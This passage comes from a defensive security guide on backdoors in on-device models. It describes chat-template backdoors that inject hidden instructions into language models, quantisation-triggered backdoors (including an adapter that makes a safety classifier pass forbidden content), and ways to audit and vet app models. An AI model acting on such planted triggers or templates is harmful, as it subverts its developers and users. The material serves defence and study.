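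Wei and colleagues collected 38,387 Android apps and found 89 models in 66 of them. Forty of the models classified images, and the researchers attacked the 11 whose purpose and labels they fully understood. The results therefore cover only models with readable labels and can't be used to estimate the share of all models an attacker could alter this way. The attack success rate averaged 96.38%, compared with 83.88% for the researchers' own version of the added branch. Average clean accuracy was 91.22% before the attack and 91.15% after.

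One of the 11 was a banknote reader. Retraining raised its clean accuracy from 99.33% to 100%, and the retrained model gave the attacker's answer for 99.80% of the marked pictures. Adding a branch to the same model instead produced the attacker's answer for 63.91% of the marked pictures and lowered clean accuracy to 96.00%.

Clean accuracy rose for five of the models, probably because they also learned from the new ordinary pictures during retraining, and fell for six. A model that recognises pneumonia lost 4.8 points, which its developer could notice in a routine test. Losses were also larger when the researchers attacked four standard models trained to distinguish 1,000 kinds of object, where BARWM lowered clean accuracy by 2.7 to 8.8 points.

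BARWM's elaborate trigger explains less of its success than the comparison with the added branch suggests. Wei and colleagues also retrained the 11 models with a plain white square in the corner of the picture as the trigger, and the attack success rate was 95.34%. Most of BARWM's advantage over the added branch therefore seems to come from retraining the model. The comparison also put the added branch at a disadvantage, because the researchers tested it with the hand-written T, the hardest trigger to detect in the original tests.

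An attacker may not need to retrain the model. Huang and colleagues describe TYPHON, a newer attack that directly calculates new values for selected weights. It can add a backdoor or make the model perform worse. The hard part is finding the weights that matter among millions. As with BARWM, a reviewer would see a familiar structure with different weights.

### Why a later test found much larger losses

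Wei and colleagues rebuilt the added branch for their comparison and got very different results from the original paper. For the four models included in both tests, the table gives the loss of clean accuracy in each test, the share of false alarms that would produce such a loss, and the attack success rate in the later test.

| Model | Loss in the original test (points) | Implied false alarms | Loss in the later test (points) | Implied false alarms | Attack success in the later test |
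|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 1.1 | 1.7% | 5.7 | 8.4% | 68.4% |
| NASNet-Mobile | 1.4 | 2.0% | 7.8 | 11.0% | 68.4% |
| ResNet50 | 0.9 | 1.3% | 36.7 | 53.9% | 87.5% |
| VGG16 | 0.9 | 1.4% | 35.0 | 54.5% | 87.5% |

The detector's false alarm rate can be estimated from the drop in accuracy on ordinary pictures. The branch leaves the original layers intact, so the altered model gets an ordinary picture wrong only if the original model would have or if the detector gives a false alarm. If the detector gives a false alarm on a share *p* of ordinary pictures, accuracy falls from *A* to about (1 − *p*)*A*. ResNet50's accuracy fell from 68.08% to 31.36% in the later test, so *p* is about 54%.

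Part of the gap comes from the choice of trigger. The later test used the hand-written T instead of the original test's alert icon, with a rebuilt detector that was 83.46% accurate. In *DeepPayload*, the T detector also gave more false alarms than the icon detector, with rates of about 4.5% and 1.2% implied by the published scores on computer-generated test pictures. If the rebuilt T detector was somewhat worse than the original, that could explain the losses on MobileNetV2 and NASNet-Mobile.

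It does not explain the results for ResNet50 and VGG16. Wei and colleagues suggest that these deeper networks are more sensitive, and that the added branch may disrupt how they extract features from a picture. This is hard to reconcile with the design, in which the branch runs beside the original layers and feeds nothing into them. The attack success rates suggest a different cause. The detector never uses the host model's results, so it should find the same share of triggers in every host. But in the later test it found 68.4% in two of the models and 87.5% in the other two, which were also the two with many false alarms. The detector was reporting triggers much more often in those two models.

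A mismatch in the input could cause this. In the widely used Keras versions, MobileNetV2 and NASNet-Mobile take pixel values between −1 and 1, while ResNet50 and VGG16 take values from about −124 to 151, with the colour channels in reverse order. The branch receives the same input as its host, so a detector trained for one scale would be unreliable on the other. Neither paper discusses this explanation, and it remains a guess until somebody repeats the test with both scales, but it fits the pattern in the table better than network depth does.

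The dispute matters less for phone apps than it seems from the numbers, because ResNet50 and VGG16 are large models that usually run on servers. Most of the models that Wei and colleagues found in real apps were versions of MobileNet, and on their 11 real models the rebuilt branch caused an average loss of 3.3 points. A reviewer should expect a loss of one to eight points, depending on how good the attacker's detector is.

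### Whether a faint trigger would survive a camera

Wei and colleagues added every trigger to a digital picture and report no test with a camera. Their experiments therefore do not show the attack they describe, in which a security camera mistakes a rifle for a mobile phone once the trigger appears in the scene.

The faint triggers are not as faint as "invisible" implies. The researchers measured them with the peak signal-to-noise ratio,

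PSNR = 10·log₁₀(255²/MSE)

where MSE is the average squared change in a pixel's value, on a scale from 0 to 255. BARWM scored 26.4 decibels on one of the test collections, which corresponds to a typical change of about 12 steps per pixel. The hand-written T scored 19.7, so it changed the picture more. A change of 12 steps is hard to see when it is spread over a whole photograph, and it might be strong enough to survive some blur and noise. The hiding technique also comes from StegaStamp, a method designed so that software can recover the hidden text from a printed and re-photographed picture.

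However, that software is a decoder trained specifically to recover the text. Nobody seems to have tested whether a backdoored banknote model would still react to the mark after a camera has captured it and the app has shrunk the picture.

The larger difficulty is that the generator can only calculate a mark for a finished picture. In the banknote reader, no picture exists until the user points the camera at a note, and then the app passes it straight to the model. To add the mark at that moment, the attacker would need code inside the app, and that code could change the spoken answer directly. The attacker could instead print a marked picture of a banknote and hand it to the user, but this amounts to forging money. Huang and colleagues call control over the input a strong and less practical assumption for attacks on phones, because users normally decide what goes into the model.

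The assumption is reasonable when the attacker supplies the picture. An app that identifies plant diseases may accept photos that someone else sent the user. In the bank's case, the fraudster may be holding the phone, and can easily provide a marked file if the app accepts a stored photo in place of a live one.

For the banknote reader, a retrained model with an ordinary sticker as its trigger is a more realistic danger. It would have no suspicious structure, and a camera could see the trigger. The white square worked almost as well as the faint marks, but Wei and colleagues always put it in the same corner of a digital picture. A sticker on a note held at an angle in poor light is harder to recognise, so 95% is probably too high an estimate for it.

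### Altered processing around an untouched model

A model gives sensible answers only if its input arrives in the form it was trained on. In 394 apps, *Beyond the Model* found three common preparation steps: resizing the picture, turning it the right way up, and dividing the colour values by 255. The attack changes the resizing or rotation code so that, for example, an upright face reaches the model on its side.

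The attack leaves the model file unchanged, so checking its hash won't detect the tampering. An assessor also has to compare the program code with the original or notice that the package has the wrong signature.

The researchers collected 1,046 apps from Google Play and found 517 that used TensorFlow Lite. Of these, 320 used ML Kit, Google's set of ready-made functions for tasks such as face detection. The researchers inserted their code into 261 of the 320, which the paper reports as a success rate of 81.56%. This rate counts every app into which they inserted the code, whether or not the app then gave wrong answers. The paper shows the effect on only two apps, in which face detection and the separation of a person from the background stopped working after a change of rotation. It gives no accuracy figures. In a further test with ML Kit's sample code, larger pictures made face detection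 slower.

This attack has no trigger. The app fails for every user from the moment it is installed, so the attack is sabotage rather than a backdoor. The attacker also cannot choose which wrong answer the model gives. An altered banknote reader might announce an upside-down five as a ten, or announce nothing, and its user would soon stop trusting it. An attacker could in principle add an "if" statement so that the code disturbs the picture only under certain conditions, but the paper does not test this.

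### Language models

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested an equivalent attack on language models in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*. Before a language model receives a conversation, a small program called a chat template arranges the messages in the format the model learned in training. The researchers' modified template inserts hidden instructions before the user's message when it contains a trigger phrase, and the model follows them. Otherwise, the template works as usual.

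The attack requires no training and changes no weights. Across 18 models, the share of factual questions answered correctly fell from 90% to 15% on average when the phrase was present, and the researchers measured no decline when it was absent. *BadTemplate* (2026), by a second group, describes a simpler version that places an instruction for the model in the template and also needs no training.

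Whether a hash of the model file can be used to detect a changed template depends on where the template is stored. GGUF, a popular file format for language models, keeps the template in the same file as the weights, so changing it changes the file's hash, but comparing only the weights would show no difference. If an app keeps its template in a separate file or in its code, the model file's hash stays the same, as with the altered rotation. This matters to developers who take a shrunken model from a public site, because volunteers, rather than the company that trained the model, often produce those files. Fogel and colleagues counted over 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026, with 3,130 different templates among them.

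Adding structure to a language model can also give it a backdoor. *Exploiting the Vulnerability of Large Language Models via Defense-Aware Architectural Backdoor* (2024) presented an early version for models that classify text, and found that fine-tuning did not remove the backdoor. In *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) built a backdoor into two language models small enough for some phones, with about 1.2% extra delay.

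None of these experiments involved a language model inside a repackaged phone app. The attacks should work there in principle, since the app would load the same kinds of file, but nobody has published success rates for attacks on such an app.

### Backdoors that appear when a model shrinks

An attacker who supplies a pre-trained model can plant a backdoor that stays inactive until the model is quantised, meaning its weights are rounded to small integers. The developer tests the model before quantising it, so the tests miss the backdoor that ships in the app.

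The rounding errors make this possible. With a scale of 0.01, rounding moves each weight by at most 0.005. If a calculation adds up 1,000 weights and the errors are randomly positive or negative, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically off by about 0.09. But if the attacker has set the weights so that nearly all the errors have the same sign, the total can be off by almost 5. This can be enough to change the model's answer, although each weight has barely moved.

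Huang and colleagues describe an attack of this kind on models with 8-bit weights. In January 2026, *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* repeated an older version of the attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. At full precision, the prepared model was about 83% accurate, the same as a comparison model with an ordinary backdoor. The prepared model became vulnerable to the trigger only after rounding, whereas the comparison model reacted to it at every precision. At 8 bits, the attack success rate on the prepared model was above 90%.

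A compromised conversion tool can also insert a backdoor. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) describes a tool that does this through the way it rounds the model's weights, while the developer's original model stays clean. A reference copy made with the same tool contains the same backdoor, so its hash matches that of the file in the app and comparing the two doesn't reveal the attack.

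According to *Quantization Blindspots* (2025), the great majority of published tests of backdoor detectors use full-precision models, so they are a poor guide to how well a detector works on the banknote reader's 8-bit model. The developer should therefore run any backdoor detector on the 8-bit file that goes into the package, even after the full-precision model has passed.

The same problem also affects language models. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) notes that rounding can bring out harmful behaviour in them without a trigger phrase. In the most recent experiment, from November 2026, Li, Zhu and colleagues (*Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*) tampered only with an adapter, a small add-on file that prepares a language model for a particular task. The main model was genuine, and the attacker did not know which rounding method the developer would choose.

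One tampered adapter was supposed to label messages as safe or unsafe. The attacker wanted it to label messages on a forbidden subject, such as controlled drugs, as safe. At full precision, it did so for 7.33% of them, the same share as the genuine adapter, so a test at that stage would show nothing unusual. After one common method reduced the main model to 4 bits, the tampered adapter labeled 70.67% of them as safe, compared with 7.67% for the genuine adapter. Across three tasks and five rounding methods, the tampered adapters gave the attacker's answer in 47.67% to 100% of the targeted cases.

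With one rounding method, a tampered adapter that chooses which function a program should call also made more mistakes on ordinary requests, which could reveal the tampering. It scored 84.90% on them, compared with 98.81% for the genuine adapter. The experiment did not include phone apps, where 4-bit language models are common because phones have limited memory.

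## How to check whether an app's model can be found and replaced

To carry out any of these attacks on a published app, an attacker must find the model and get the app to run a changed one. An assessor can test whether both are possible on the finished app, without knowing how the developer trained the model. This audit has five questions. The assessor needs the developer's permission and preferably the developer's help, because some of the questions can be answered much more clearly with a test build than with the published package.

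### Secrecy and integrity

The questions concern a model's secrecy and its integrity. A model has secrecy if outsiders cannot read its structure and weights, and integrity if nobody can change or swap it unnoticed. The survey by Huang and colleagues defines the two separately, but many studies just call a model "protected", usually meaning secrecy. Most of these studies are about theft, which harms a company when a competitor copies its expensive model. The user of a banknote reader may lose money if someone changes its model, but not if someone only copies it.

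Apple protects the models in its operating systems against tampering but does little to keep them secret. Agyemang and colleagues collected 1,137 model files and related data files from Apple's software and found readable weights in 368 of them. On an ordinary iPhone, changes to the models on the signed system volume can't survive a restart. The researchers suspended this protection on a jailbroken test device and changed 16 bytes in a small model that chooses between grouping events and showing the most recent one. This reversed its answer on seven of eight test inputs. They saw no other check that could have caught the change, so the models' integrity depended entirely on the signed volume. Third-party apps are not stored there, so their developers can't rely on the same protection.

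An attacker may also be able to replace a model without being able to read it. Suppose the bank encrypts its face model, and the app decrypts whatever file it finds in its model folder. The bank replaced last year's model because it had a weakness. Someone who can write to the folder can put last year's encrypted file back, and the app will run the old model even though the attacker has read neither file.

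Researchers have done a weaker version of this in tests on real apps. *THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that adds a hidden ownership mark to the models in published apps. Two of the apps, one for recognising skin cancer and one that warns visually impaired people of obstacles, came with encrypted models. The researchers recovered the models from the phone's memory while the apps were running, changed them and put them back, and both apps kept working. Encryption hid the models from anyone who only opened the app package, but it did not make the apps reject a different model.

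### The five questions

| Question | Property | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an outsider recognise the model file in the package? | Secrecy | A search by name, folder and content finds no model | The file has a standard ending or a standard marker inside |
| Does the package hold the model in encrypted form, and where is the key? | Secrecy | The file is encrypted and the key is outside the package | The file is readable, or the key is in the app's own code or files |
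| Does the app still run if the model changes? | Integrity | The app detects the change and does not use the model | The app works as usual |
| Does the app run under another signature? | Integrity | The app stops, or the server refuses to deal with it | The app works as usual |
| Where do downloaded models land, and who can write there? | Integrity | Only the app can write there, and it checks each file before using it | Other apps can write there, or the app loads any file with the right name |

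The banknote reader can fail the first two questions and still be safe if it passes the other three. The bank's app also needs to keep its face model secret, because someone who can read the model can use it to design pictures that fool the genuine app.

### Finding the file

Searching for file names is a poor test on its own. In a manual check of 100 apps, *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun et al., 2020) found that 24 followed no clear naming convention for their models. The most common file extension was .bin, which many other kinds of file also use. An assessor who searched only for .tflite files would pass apps whose models an attacker could find in minutes.

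The contents are more reliable. LiteRT files have the letters TFL3 near the beginning, and files for other engines have similar markers. Guyomard and colleagues used the TFL3 marker to find SafetyCore's nudity detector among the files the service had downloaded. The model was not encrypted. With a copy of it, they calculated slight changes to harmless pictures that made Google Messages blur them as explicit. They report that the same method also keeps explicit pictures from being blurred.

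SafetyCore therefore failed the first two questions, even though its model had a security function and came from the engine's developer. But the researchers altered pictures, not the model, so their study provides no evidence on whether anyone could replace the model.

Some apps have no model file to find because the developer has compiled the model into program code. These apps pass the check for now, but may not later. In *NeuroDeX*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) used a language model and observations of the running program to turn such code back into ordinary models. They tested 96 compiled programs made from 12 common models. For the 88 that did not use quantisation, the recovered models were nearly identical to the originals. The other eight were harder to recover, and the recovered versions averaged 72% accuracy. An assessor who passes an app for this reason should record the date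 and repeat the test when tools for recovering models improve.

### Reading the file

Assessors can usually distinguish an encrypted file from a readable one by its entropy, which measures how evenly the 256 possible byte values occur in it:

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the share of bytes with the value *i*. If all 256 values are equally common, *H* is 8, the maximum. Well-encrypted files score very close to 8. Sun and colleagues found that unencrypted models typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5, and they set the threshold for encryption at 7.99.

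Compressed files also have high entropy, so the assessor has to rule them out first. The test can miss weak scrambling. If a developer uses a fixed table to replace every byte value with another, a standard engine can no longer read the file, but its entropy stays the same. Missing this kind of scrambling is acceptable in an audit, because it is easy to undo and should not count as encryption.

An encrypted model file only partly passes the check until the assessor knows where the key is. The app has to decrypt the model before running it, so if the key is in the package, an attacker can use it to read the model and to encrypt a replacement that the app will accept. Adding more layers of encryption doesn't solve this. Sun and colleagues found readable models in the memory of a loan app whose developer had encrypted each model, packed the encrypted files together and encrypted the result again.

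Later work most often cites the counts from Sun and colleagues, who collected 46,753 Android apps and found models in 1,468 of them. Of the apps with models, 602 (41%) left them unencrypted. This average depends heavily on two Chinese stores that supplied most of the apps. On Google Play, only 26% of the apps with models encrypted them, compared with 66% on 360 Mobile Assistant, the largest source. The better comparison for an app on Google Play is therefore that store's unencrypted rate of 74%.

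Of the 866 apps that did protect their models, the researchers tried 82, got the machine learning feature to run in 29, and extracted models from 18. That is 62% of the 29 and 22% of the 82, so the study's other well-known figure, that they could extract models from 66% of protected apps, needs correcting. Many of the other apps they tried required a local phone number or bank account, so those failures are not evidence of good encryption. The 18 successes matter beyond those apps because 347 apps used the same models and protection.

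In *DeMistify*, Ren, Zuo and colleagues examined 1,511 popular apps from Google Play as of September 2021. Of the 15,435 models inside, 61% were readable, 37% were in a custom format that common tools could not open, and only 2% were encrypted. The paper's introduction gives 821 as the number of apps with custom-format models, but its results give 1,025; 821 is the number of apps with obfuscated code.

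In *DeMistify*, researchers got the machine learning functions in 1,250 apps to process inputs of their choice and return correct results, a success rate of 82.73%. They did not have to read or change the models. They succeeded with 92% of the apps that used a custom model format, compared with 68% of those with readable models. The overall success rate is relevant to theft and to attackers who want to try out many pictures, but an assessor shouldn't cite it as evidence about tampering, because it does not measure whether a model can be replaced.

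Both studies describe apps that are now at least five years old. *THEMIS* is newer and found 1,345 readable models and 21 encrypted ones in 403 apps from Google Play. Encryption may not have become rarer, though, because *THEMIS* searched only for files with names typical of TensorFlow Lite and would have missed most custom formats.

Evidence on iPhone apps is more limited. In *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2023) collected 2,907 apps up to September 2022 and found 1,883 models in 334 of them. They chose some apps because those apps were likely to contain models, so the 2,312 top free apps are a fairer sample. Of these, 190, or about 8%, had models.

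Hu and colleagues describe Core ML models as only partly readable, with a visible structure but hidden weights. Altered pictures still fooled all ten of the Core ML models the team selected, with an average success rate of 75%. According to the survey by Huang and colleagues, the attack used the Android versions of the same apps as stand-ins. An assessor of an iPhone app should therefore check its Android version too, since a readable copy of the model there reveals much of what the iPhone version hides.

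The weights may also have been hidden because the tools to read them were missing. Agyemang and colleagues later read weights directly from Apple's compiled Core ML files and converted 155 of 855 models into a form that standard software can open and run. These were Apple's own system models, but third-party apps use the same format.

### Changing the model and the signature separately

Swapping the model in a published app also breaks the app's signature, so if the altered app won't run, the assessor can't tell whether it detected the new model or the broken signature. The assessor can find out by testing three builds from the developer.

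| Model | Signed with | Attack it imitates | If the app works as usual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Another key | A copy with no change to the model | The app does not check its signature |
| Changed | The developer's key | A compromised build machine or a stolen key | The app does not check its model |
| Changed | Another key | Repackaging | Neither check exists, or neither works |

The changed model must still work, with the same structure and slightly different weights. A damaged file stops almost any app, so the test could seem to pass even if the app doesn't check the model. If the app compares the model with a stored hash, the second build must keep the original model's hash. Otherwise the developer's tools may update the hash along with the model, and the app will accept the change.

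The assessor also has to use the feature that needs the model, because many apps load a model only when the user opens that feature. A crash at that point is better than a wrong answer, but the user can't tell it from an ordinary bug. For the banknote reader, a good pass would be a spoken message that the app cannot verify its model and that the user should reinstall the app from the official store.

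The best-known evidence comes from *DeepPayload*, which tried the third combination on real apps. A search of 43,507 Google Play apps found 116 with TensorFlow or TensorFlow Lite models. An automatic tool then added the backdoor to each model and rebuilt the app.

| Result | Apps | Protected by design? |
|---|---|---|
| The app kept working with the changed model | 54 | No |
| The app had a defence against repackaging | 34 | Yes |
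| The tool could not read the model | 18 | Probably not |
| The model took inputs other than colour pictures | 8 | No |
| The model used an incompatible data type | 2 | No |

The researchers considered only the 34 apps with defences against repackaging to have valid protection. Some of these apps check their own signature and crash if it is not the developer's. The other 28 failures came from limits of the tool. For example, a speech recognition app was safe only because the researchers had built a trigger detector for pictures, and an attacker could build one for sound. The cause is less clear for the 18 models that the tool could not read. A developer may have chosen a custom format to keep outsiders away, or the format may equally have been an unfamiliar version of the software. An attacker could add support for either.

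The counts may also understate how common the defence was. The tool had to read and change a model before it rebuilt the app, so the 28 apps where it failed at an earlier step probably never faced the repackaging test, and some of them may have had the same defence. Of the 88 apps that did face the test, 34 (39%) resisted repackaging.

The 54 apps that kept working, meaning they ran normally without crashing, included a payment app with more than 100 million downloads and a bank's app. The researchers demonstrated the trigger only in the three apps described earlier. They submitted the altered apps to VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus programs, and none of the programs reported a problem, so a clean antivirus scan can't be used to answer any of the five questions.

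*THEMIS* reports the most recent comparable trial. Its ownership mark works like a backdoor, triggered by a certain pattern in the picture. The researchers changed the models in 327 of the 403 apps (81.14%). They counted an app as a success only if it ran without interruption and gave the expected answer to a marked picture, a stricter test than the one in *DeepPayload*. One was a cash reader with over 26,000 downloads. The whole process took 49 seconds with the fastest method, and the app then identified a marked picture of a 20-euro note as 50 euros.

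Much of the rise from 47% to 81% probably comes from better tools, so it does not show that apps became less secure. *THEMIS* attributes its 76 failures to defences against repackaging and to encrypted models that could not be extracted. There were only two such models, so at least 74 of the apps, or 18% of the total, must have resisted repackaging. That is a smaller share than in the older trial, but the samples differ. *DeepPayload* included the 20,000 most popular apps on Google Play, whose developers can probably afford more protection, while *THEMIS* used apps from categories where image recognition is common.

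Both trials concern Android, and nobody seems to have published an equivalent for iPhone apps. Even on Android, passing the signature question covers only one route of attack. According to *DeepPayload*, an attacker may still reach the app's model through memory, storage or the network.

### Models that arrive after installation

Neither trial included models that the app downloads later. *DeepPayload* left them out because they are hard to analyse in large numbers. Sun and colleagues estimated how common they are by looking for apps that had a machine learning library but no model, and found 109. This method misses any app that comes with one model and downloads another, so the true number was probably higher.

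To check a single app, the assessor installs it, uses the feature that uses the model, and notes which new files appear and where. If the model is saved in storage that other apps can write to, the app fails unless it verifies the file every time it loads it.

Private storage keeps out other apps, but not a person who has full control of the phone. This protection is usually enough for the banknote reader but not for the bank, because a fraudster may have unlocked their own phone to get that control.

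The assessor then tests whether the app checks what it receives. The developer's test server delivers a working model with slightly different weights, from the usual address and under the usual name. The app fails if it loads this model, because it is relying on the address instead of checking the file. A second test uses an older, genuine version of the model. If the app accepts it, an attacker can bring back a model that the developer has withdrawn, as in the bank's example. The developer may have good reasons to allow older versions, such as undoing a faulty update, but should then be able to say which ones the app accepts.

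Some models also change legitimately on the phone. Core ML allows an app to retrain a model with the user's own data, and Agyemang and colleagues found three of Apple's system models with this option enabled. They point out that such an update can't be told apart from tampering, since both replace weights in a file that the software expects to change. A retrained model's hash will differ from that of the reference copy even if nobody has tampered with it. An assessor should ask whether the model learns on the device before treating a different hash as a sign of an attack. If it does, the developer can keep an unchanged base model alongside the retrained one, so that the base model's hash can still be checked.

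## Vetting a model before it goes into the app

An app can pass all five audit questions and still contain a backdoor, because the audit does not test whether the developer chose a safe model. If the pre-trained model already had a backdoor, the app will still carry the developer's valid signature, so the developer has to check the model for backdoors before putting it in the app.

Cybersecurity agencies from eight countries have issued joint guidance on AI supply chains. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published it in October, and NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), released in March, has the same text. The guidance recommends trusted sources, hashes, signatures, bills of materials and testing, but does not cover converting a model to run on a phone. The table adds that step and lists the whole process in order.

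| Step | What it can reveal | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the source | A publisher with no track record or documentation | A reputable publisher with poisoned training data |
| Fix one version by its hash | Any later change to the file | A backdoor already in that version |
| Verify the publisher's signature | A file from somebody else, or one that changed after signing | A backdoor that the publisher signed |
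| Record the model in a bill of materials | Which releases contain a model that later turns out to be bad | Anything nobody has discovered yet |
| Inspect the structure | An added branch | Changed weights |
| Test the behaviour | Poor accuracy, and backdoors with small, simple triggers | Rare or well-hidden triggers |
| Repeat the tests after conversion | Backdoors that appear with rounding or come from the conversion tool | The same triggers as before |

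### Choosing a source and fixing the version

NCSC New Zealand advises developers to prefer reputable publishers but to treat everything from the web as untrusted. A good model page describes the training data, the tests and the known limitations. The guidance also recommends file formats that hold only data. These formats stop a model from running an attacker's code when somebody loads it, but they don't protect against malicious weights. The NSA (2025) released separate joint guidance on securing training data in May 2025.

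The developer of the banknote reader may have to choose between a general image model from a large company and a ready-made banknote model from an unknown account. The ready-made model saves work, but its publisher knows the labels and can build in a backdoor that makes the model answer "fifty". The publisher of a general model does not know which apps will use it. Because the developer replaces the general model's last layer with one for banknotes, an attacker probably can't choose the spoken answer in advance, although a backdoor in the earlier layers could still affect it.

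The same model name can later lead to a different file, because publishers update their pages and attackers sometimes take over accounts. The developer should download one version, record its hash and make the build stop if a later download doesn't match. NCSC New Zealand suggests keeping a registry of approved versions and testing each new version before approving it. A matching hash shows only that the file is the one the developer tested, so the file may still have problems that the tests missed.

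### What a model's signature proves

The publisher has to sign the file to show who made it, because a hash does not. OpenSSF, an open-source software security foundation, maintains a tool that signs models of any format and size. The tool hashes the model's files and signs the hashes together, so changing any file invalidates the signature. The publisher can use an ordinary key pair, a self-signed certificate or Sigstore, a free signing service.

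To sign a model with Sigstore, the publisher logs in to an existing account, such as a company email account. Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that links the signature to that account, and records the signature in a public log. A developer checking the signature has to state which account it should come from, as the instructions in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* show. An attacker can upload a backdoored copy under a similar name and validly sign it with their own account, and only a developer who knows the real publisher's account will notice.

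According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025), a verified signature confirms that the model is "exactly what was intended by its creators", but it does not show what they intended. Google (2023) gives PoisonGPT, the altered language model from Mithril Security, as an attack that signatures would expose, because the tampered model would either fail verification or be traceable to whoever signed it. This works for a copy altered after release, but if poisoned pictures got into the publisher's training data, the publisher will sign the backdoored model in good faith. Google adds that signing cannot resolve every question about a model, and proposes combining it with a record of how the publisher built the model.

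The publisher's signature does not cover the converted file, so the developer should verify the original, convert it, and then hash or sign the result.

Model signing is fairly new. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version of the OpenSSF tool on 4 April 2025. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, approved its own paper, *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), that September. OpenSSF thanks contributors from Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta and other companies, but a company can contribute to the tool without signing its own models. The clearest report of actual use comes from HiddenLayer, a security company that helps lead the project. It says that NVIDIA's NGC model catalogue is adopting the standard.

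Nobody seems to have published a count of signed models, but developers should expect many to be unsigned. For an unsigned model, the developer should at least get the hash from somewhere other than the download page, because an attacker who controls that page can change both the file and the hash.

### Recording the model in a bill of materials

A bill of materials lists the components of a product. NCSC New Zealand tells organisations to require one for the AI they buy and to maintain their own. It also refers them to a machine learning version of CycloneDX, an existing format for software bills of materials.

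For the banknote reader, the record should include the pre-trained model's publisher, version and hash, the account that signed it, and the photographs used for further training. It should also include the conversion tool's name and version, since a compromised tool can insert a backdoor, and the hash of the final file. The developer can't detect a backdoor by keeping this record, but if researchers find one in the pre-trained model two years later, the developer can quickly tell which releases of the app contain it.

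### Inspecting the structure

A model file lists its layers, so a developer can draw the model as a diagram and compare it with the published design. MobileNetV2 is a long chain of similar blocks, with short side paths that rejoin the chain a few layers later. The branch added in *DeepPayload* would stand out as a second route that bypasses the main chain. The developer should trace every path from the input to the output and be able to explain its purpose.

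Counting the parameters is a quick first check. A standard design has a fixed number of parameters, so the branch's extra 30,625 would need an explanation.

Models with retrained weights, as in BARWM, pass this inspection because their layers and connections are unchanged. Reading the weights one by one does not help either, because a weight of 0.24 is no more suspicious than one of 0.23. Some detectors instead look for statistical patterns across all the weights. The most extensive tests of this approach come from TrojAI, a programme that the American intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020. According to its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), weight analysis is fast and works best on smaller models when the tester has a set of reference models. Phone models are small enough, but few app developers have a collection of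 clean and backdoored models of the same design.

### Searching for the trigger

To test a model's behaviour, the developer first measures its accuracy on photographs they took themselves and the publisher has never seen. This finds a badly trained model but rarely a backdoor. To look for a backdoor, a detector can use the model to reconstruct a possible trigger, a method called trigger inversion. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) described the classic version.

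Their method treats a backdoor as a shortcut. To make a clean model call every banknote a fifty, somebody would have to change a large part of each picture. In a model with a backdoor for "fifty", a change the size of a sticker is enough. Neural Cleanse measures the smallest sufficient change for every label and looks for one that is unusually small:

1. The developer collects clean photographs with correct labels and picks one label, *t*, as the suspected target.
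2. The program searches for a small patch that makes the model give the answer *t* for almost all the photographs.
3. It repeats the search for every other label.
4. It compares the sizes of the patches and flags any label whose patch is much smaller than the rest.

In the second step, the program changes each photograph *x* into

*x′* = (1 − *m*)·*x* + *m*·Δ

where Δ holds the colours of the patch and *m* is a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. At 0 the pixel keeps its colour, and at 1 the patch covers it completely. The program then adjusts *m* and Δ to make this sum as small as possible:

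loss(*f*(*x′*), *t*) + *λ*·|*m*|

The first term is large when the model *f* does not output *t*. The second is the sum of all the mask values, which is roughly the number of pixels covered. The weight *λ* sets how strongly the search favours small patches, and the program keeps adjusting it so that the patch works on more than 99% of the photographs.

Suppose the banknote reader recognises all seven euro notes, and the patches for 5, 10, 20, 50, 100, 200 and 500 euros cover 920, 1,050, 880, 140, 1,100, 970 and 1,010 pixels. The median size is 970 pixels. The patches differ from it by 50, 80, 90, 830, 130, 0 and 40 pixels, and the median difference is 80. A label's anomaly index is the difference between its patch size and the median size, divided by 1.4826 times the median difference. For the 50-euro note this is 830/(1.4826 × 80), or about 7. Neural Cleanse flags unusually small patches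 with an index above 2, so it reports a probable backdoor for "fifty". No other note has an index above 1.1.

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models, with triggers covering about 1% to 7% of the picture. All six had an index above 3, while their clean counterparts stayed below 2. On a model that recognised 1,283 faces, the search took 14.6 seconds per label and 5.2 hours in total. A shortcut reduced the total to 1.3 hours. The full search also falsely flagged 23 of that model's labels as backdoored.

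The method assumes that the trigger works on every kind of input. A thief with marked fives only needs the model to read fives as fifties, and the patch that makes it read all notes as fifties may then be no smaller than usual. A developer can search each pair of labels separately, which takes 42 searches for seven notes but would take over 1.6 million for 1,283 faces, or about nine months at the same speed. The bank's face model produces an embedding and has no labels to search, so the bank would have to adapt the method, for example by testing whether one small patch brings many different faces close to the same stored embedding.

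### How well newer detectors work

Trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitions, according to Reese and colleagues. The organisers made the task harder than in the original tests. Some triggers worked only on one kind of object, in one part of the picture or in one colour. Others changed the colours of the whole picture, like a photo filter, so there was no small patch to find.

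The programme scored detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. For models that answer questions about pictures, with a trigger split between the picture and the question, one new method raised the AUC from 0.6 to 0.92. Another detector scored 1 on a set of language models from April 2024, but that test was easy because the models had learned their trigger phrases so thoroughly that they tended to complete them when given the first word.

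Detectors also find triggers that nobody planted, so a positive result is not proof of an attack. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass, for example, may treat grass as a sign of a cow. Reese and colleagues call such accidental shortcuts "natural Trojans". If any small green patch can make the banknote reader's model answer "fifty", the model is unsafe whether or not somebody intended it.

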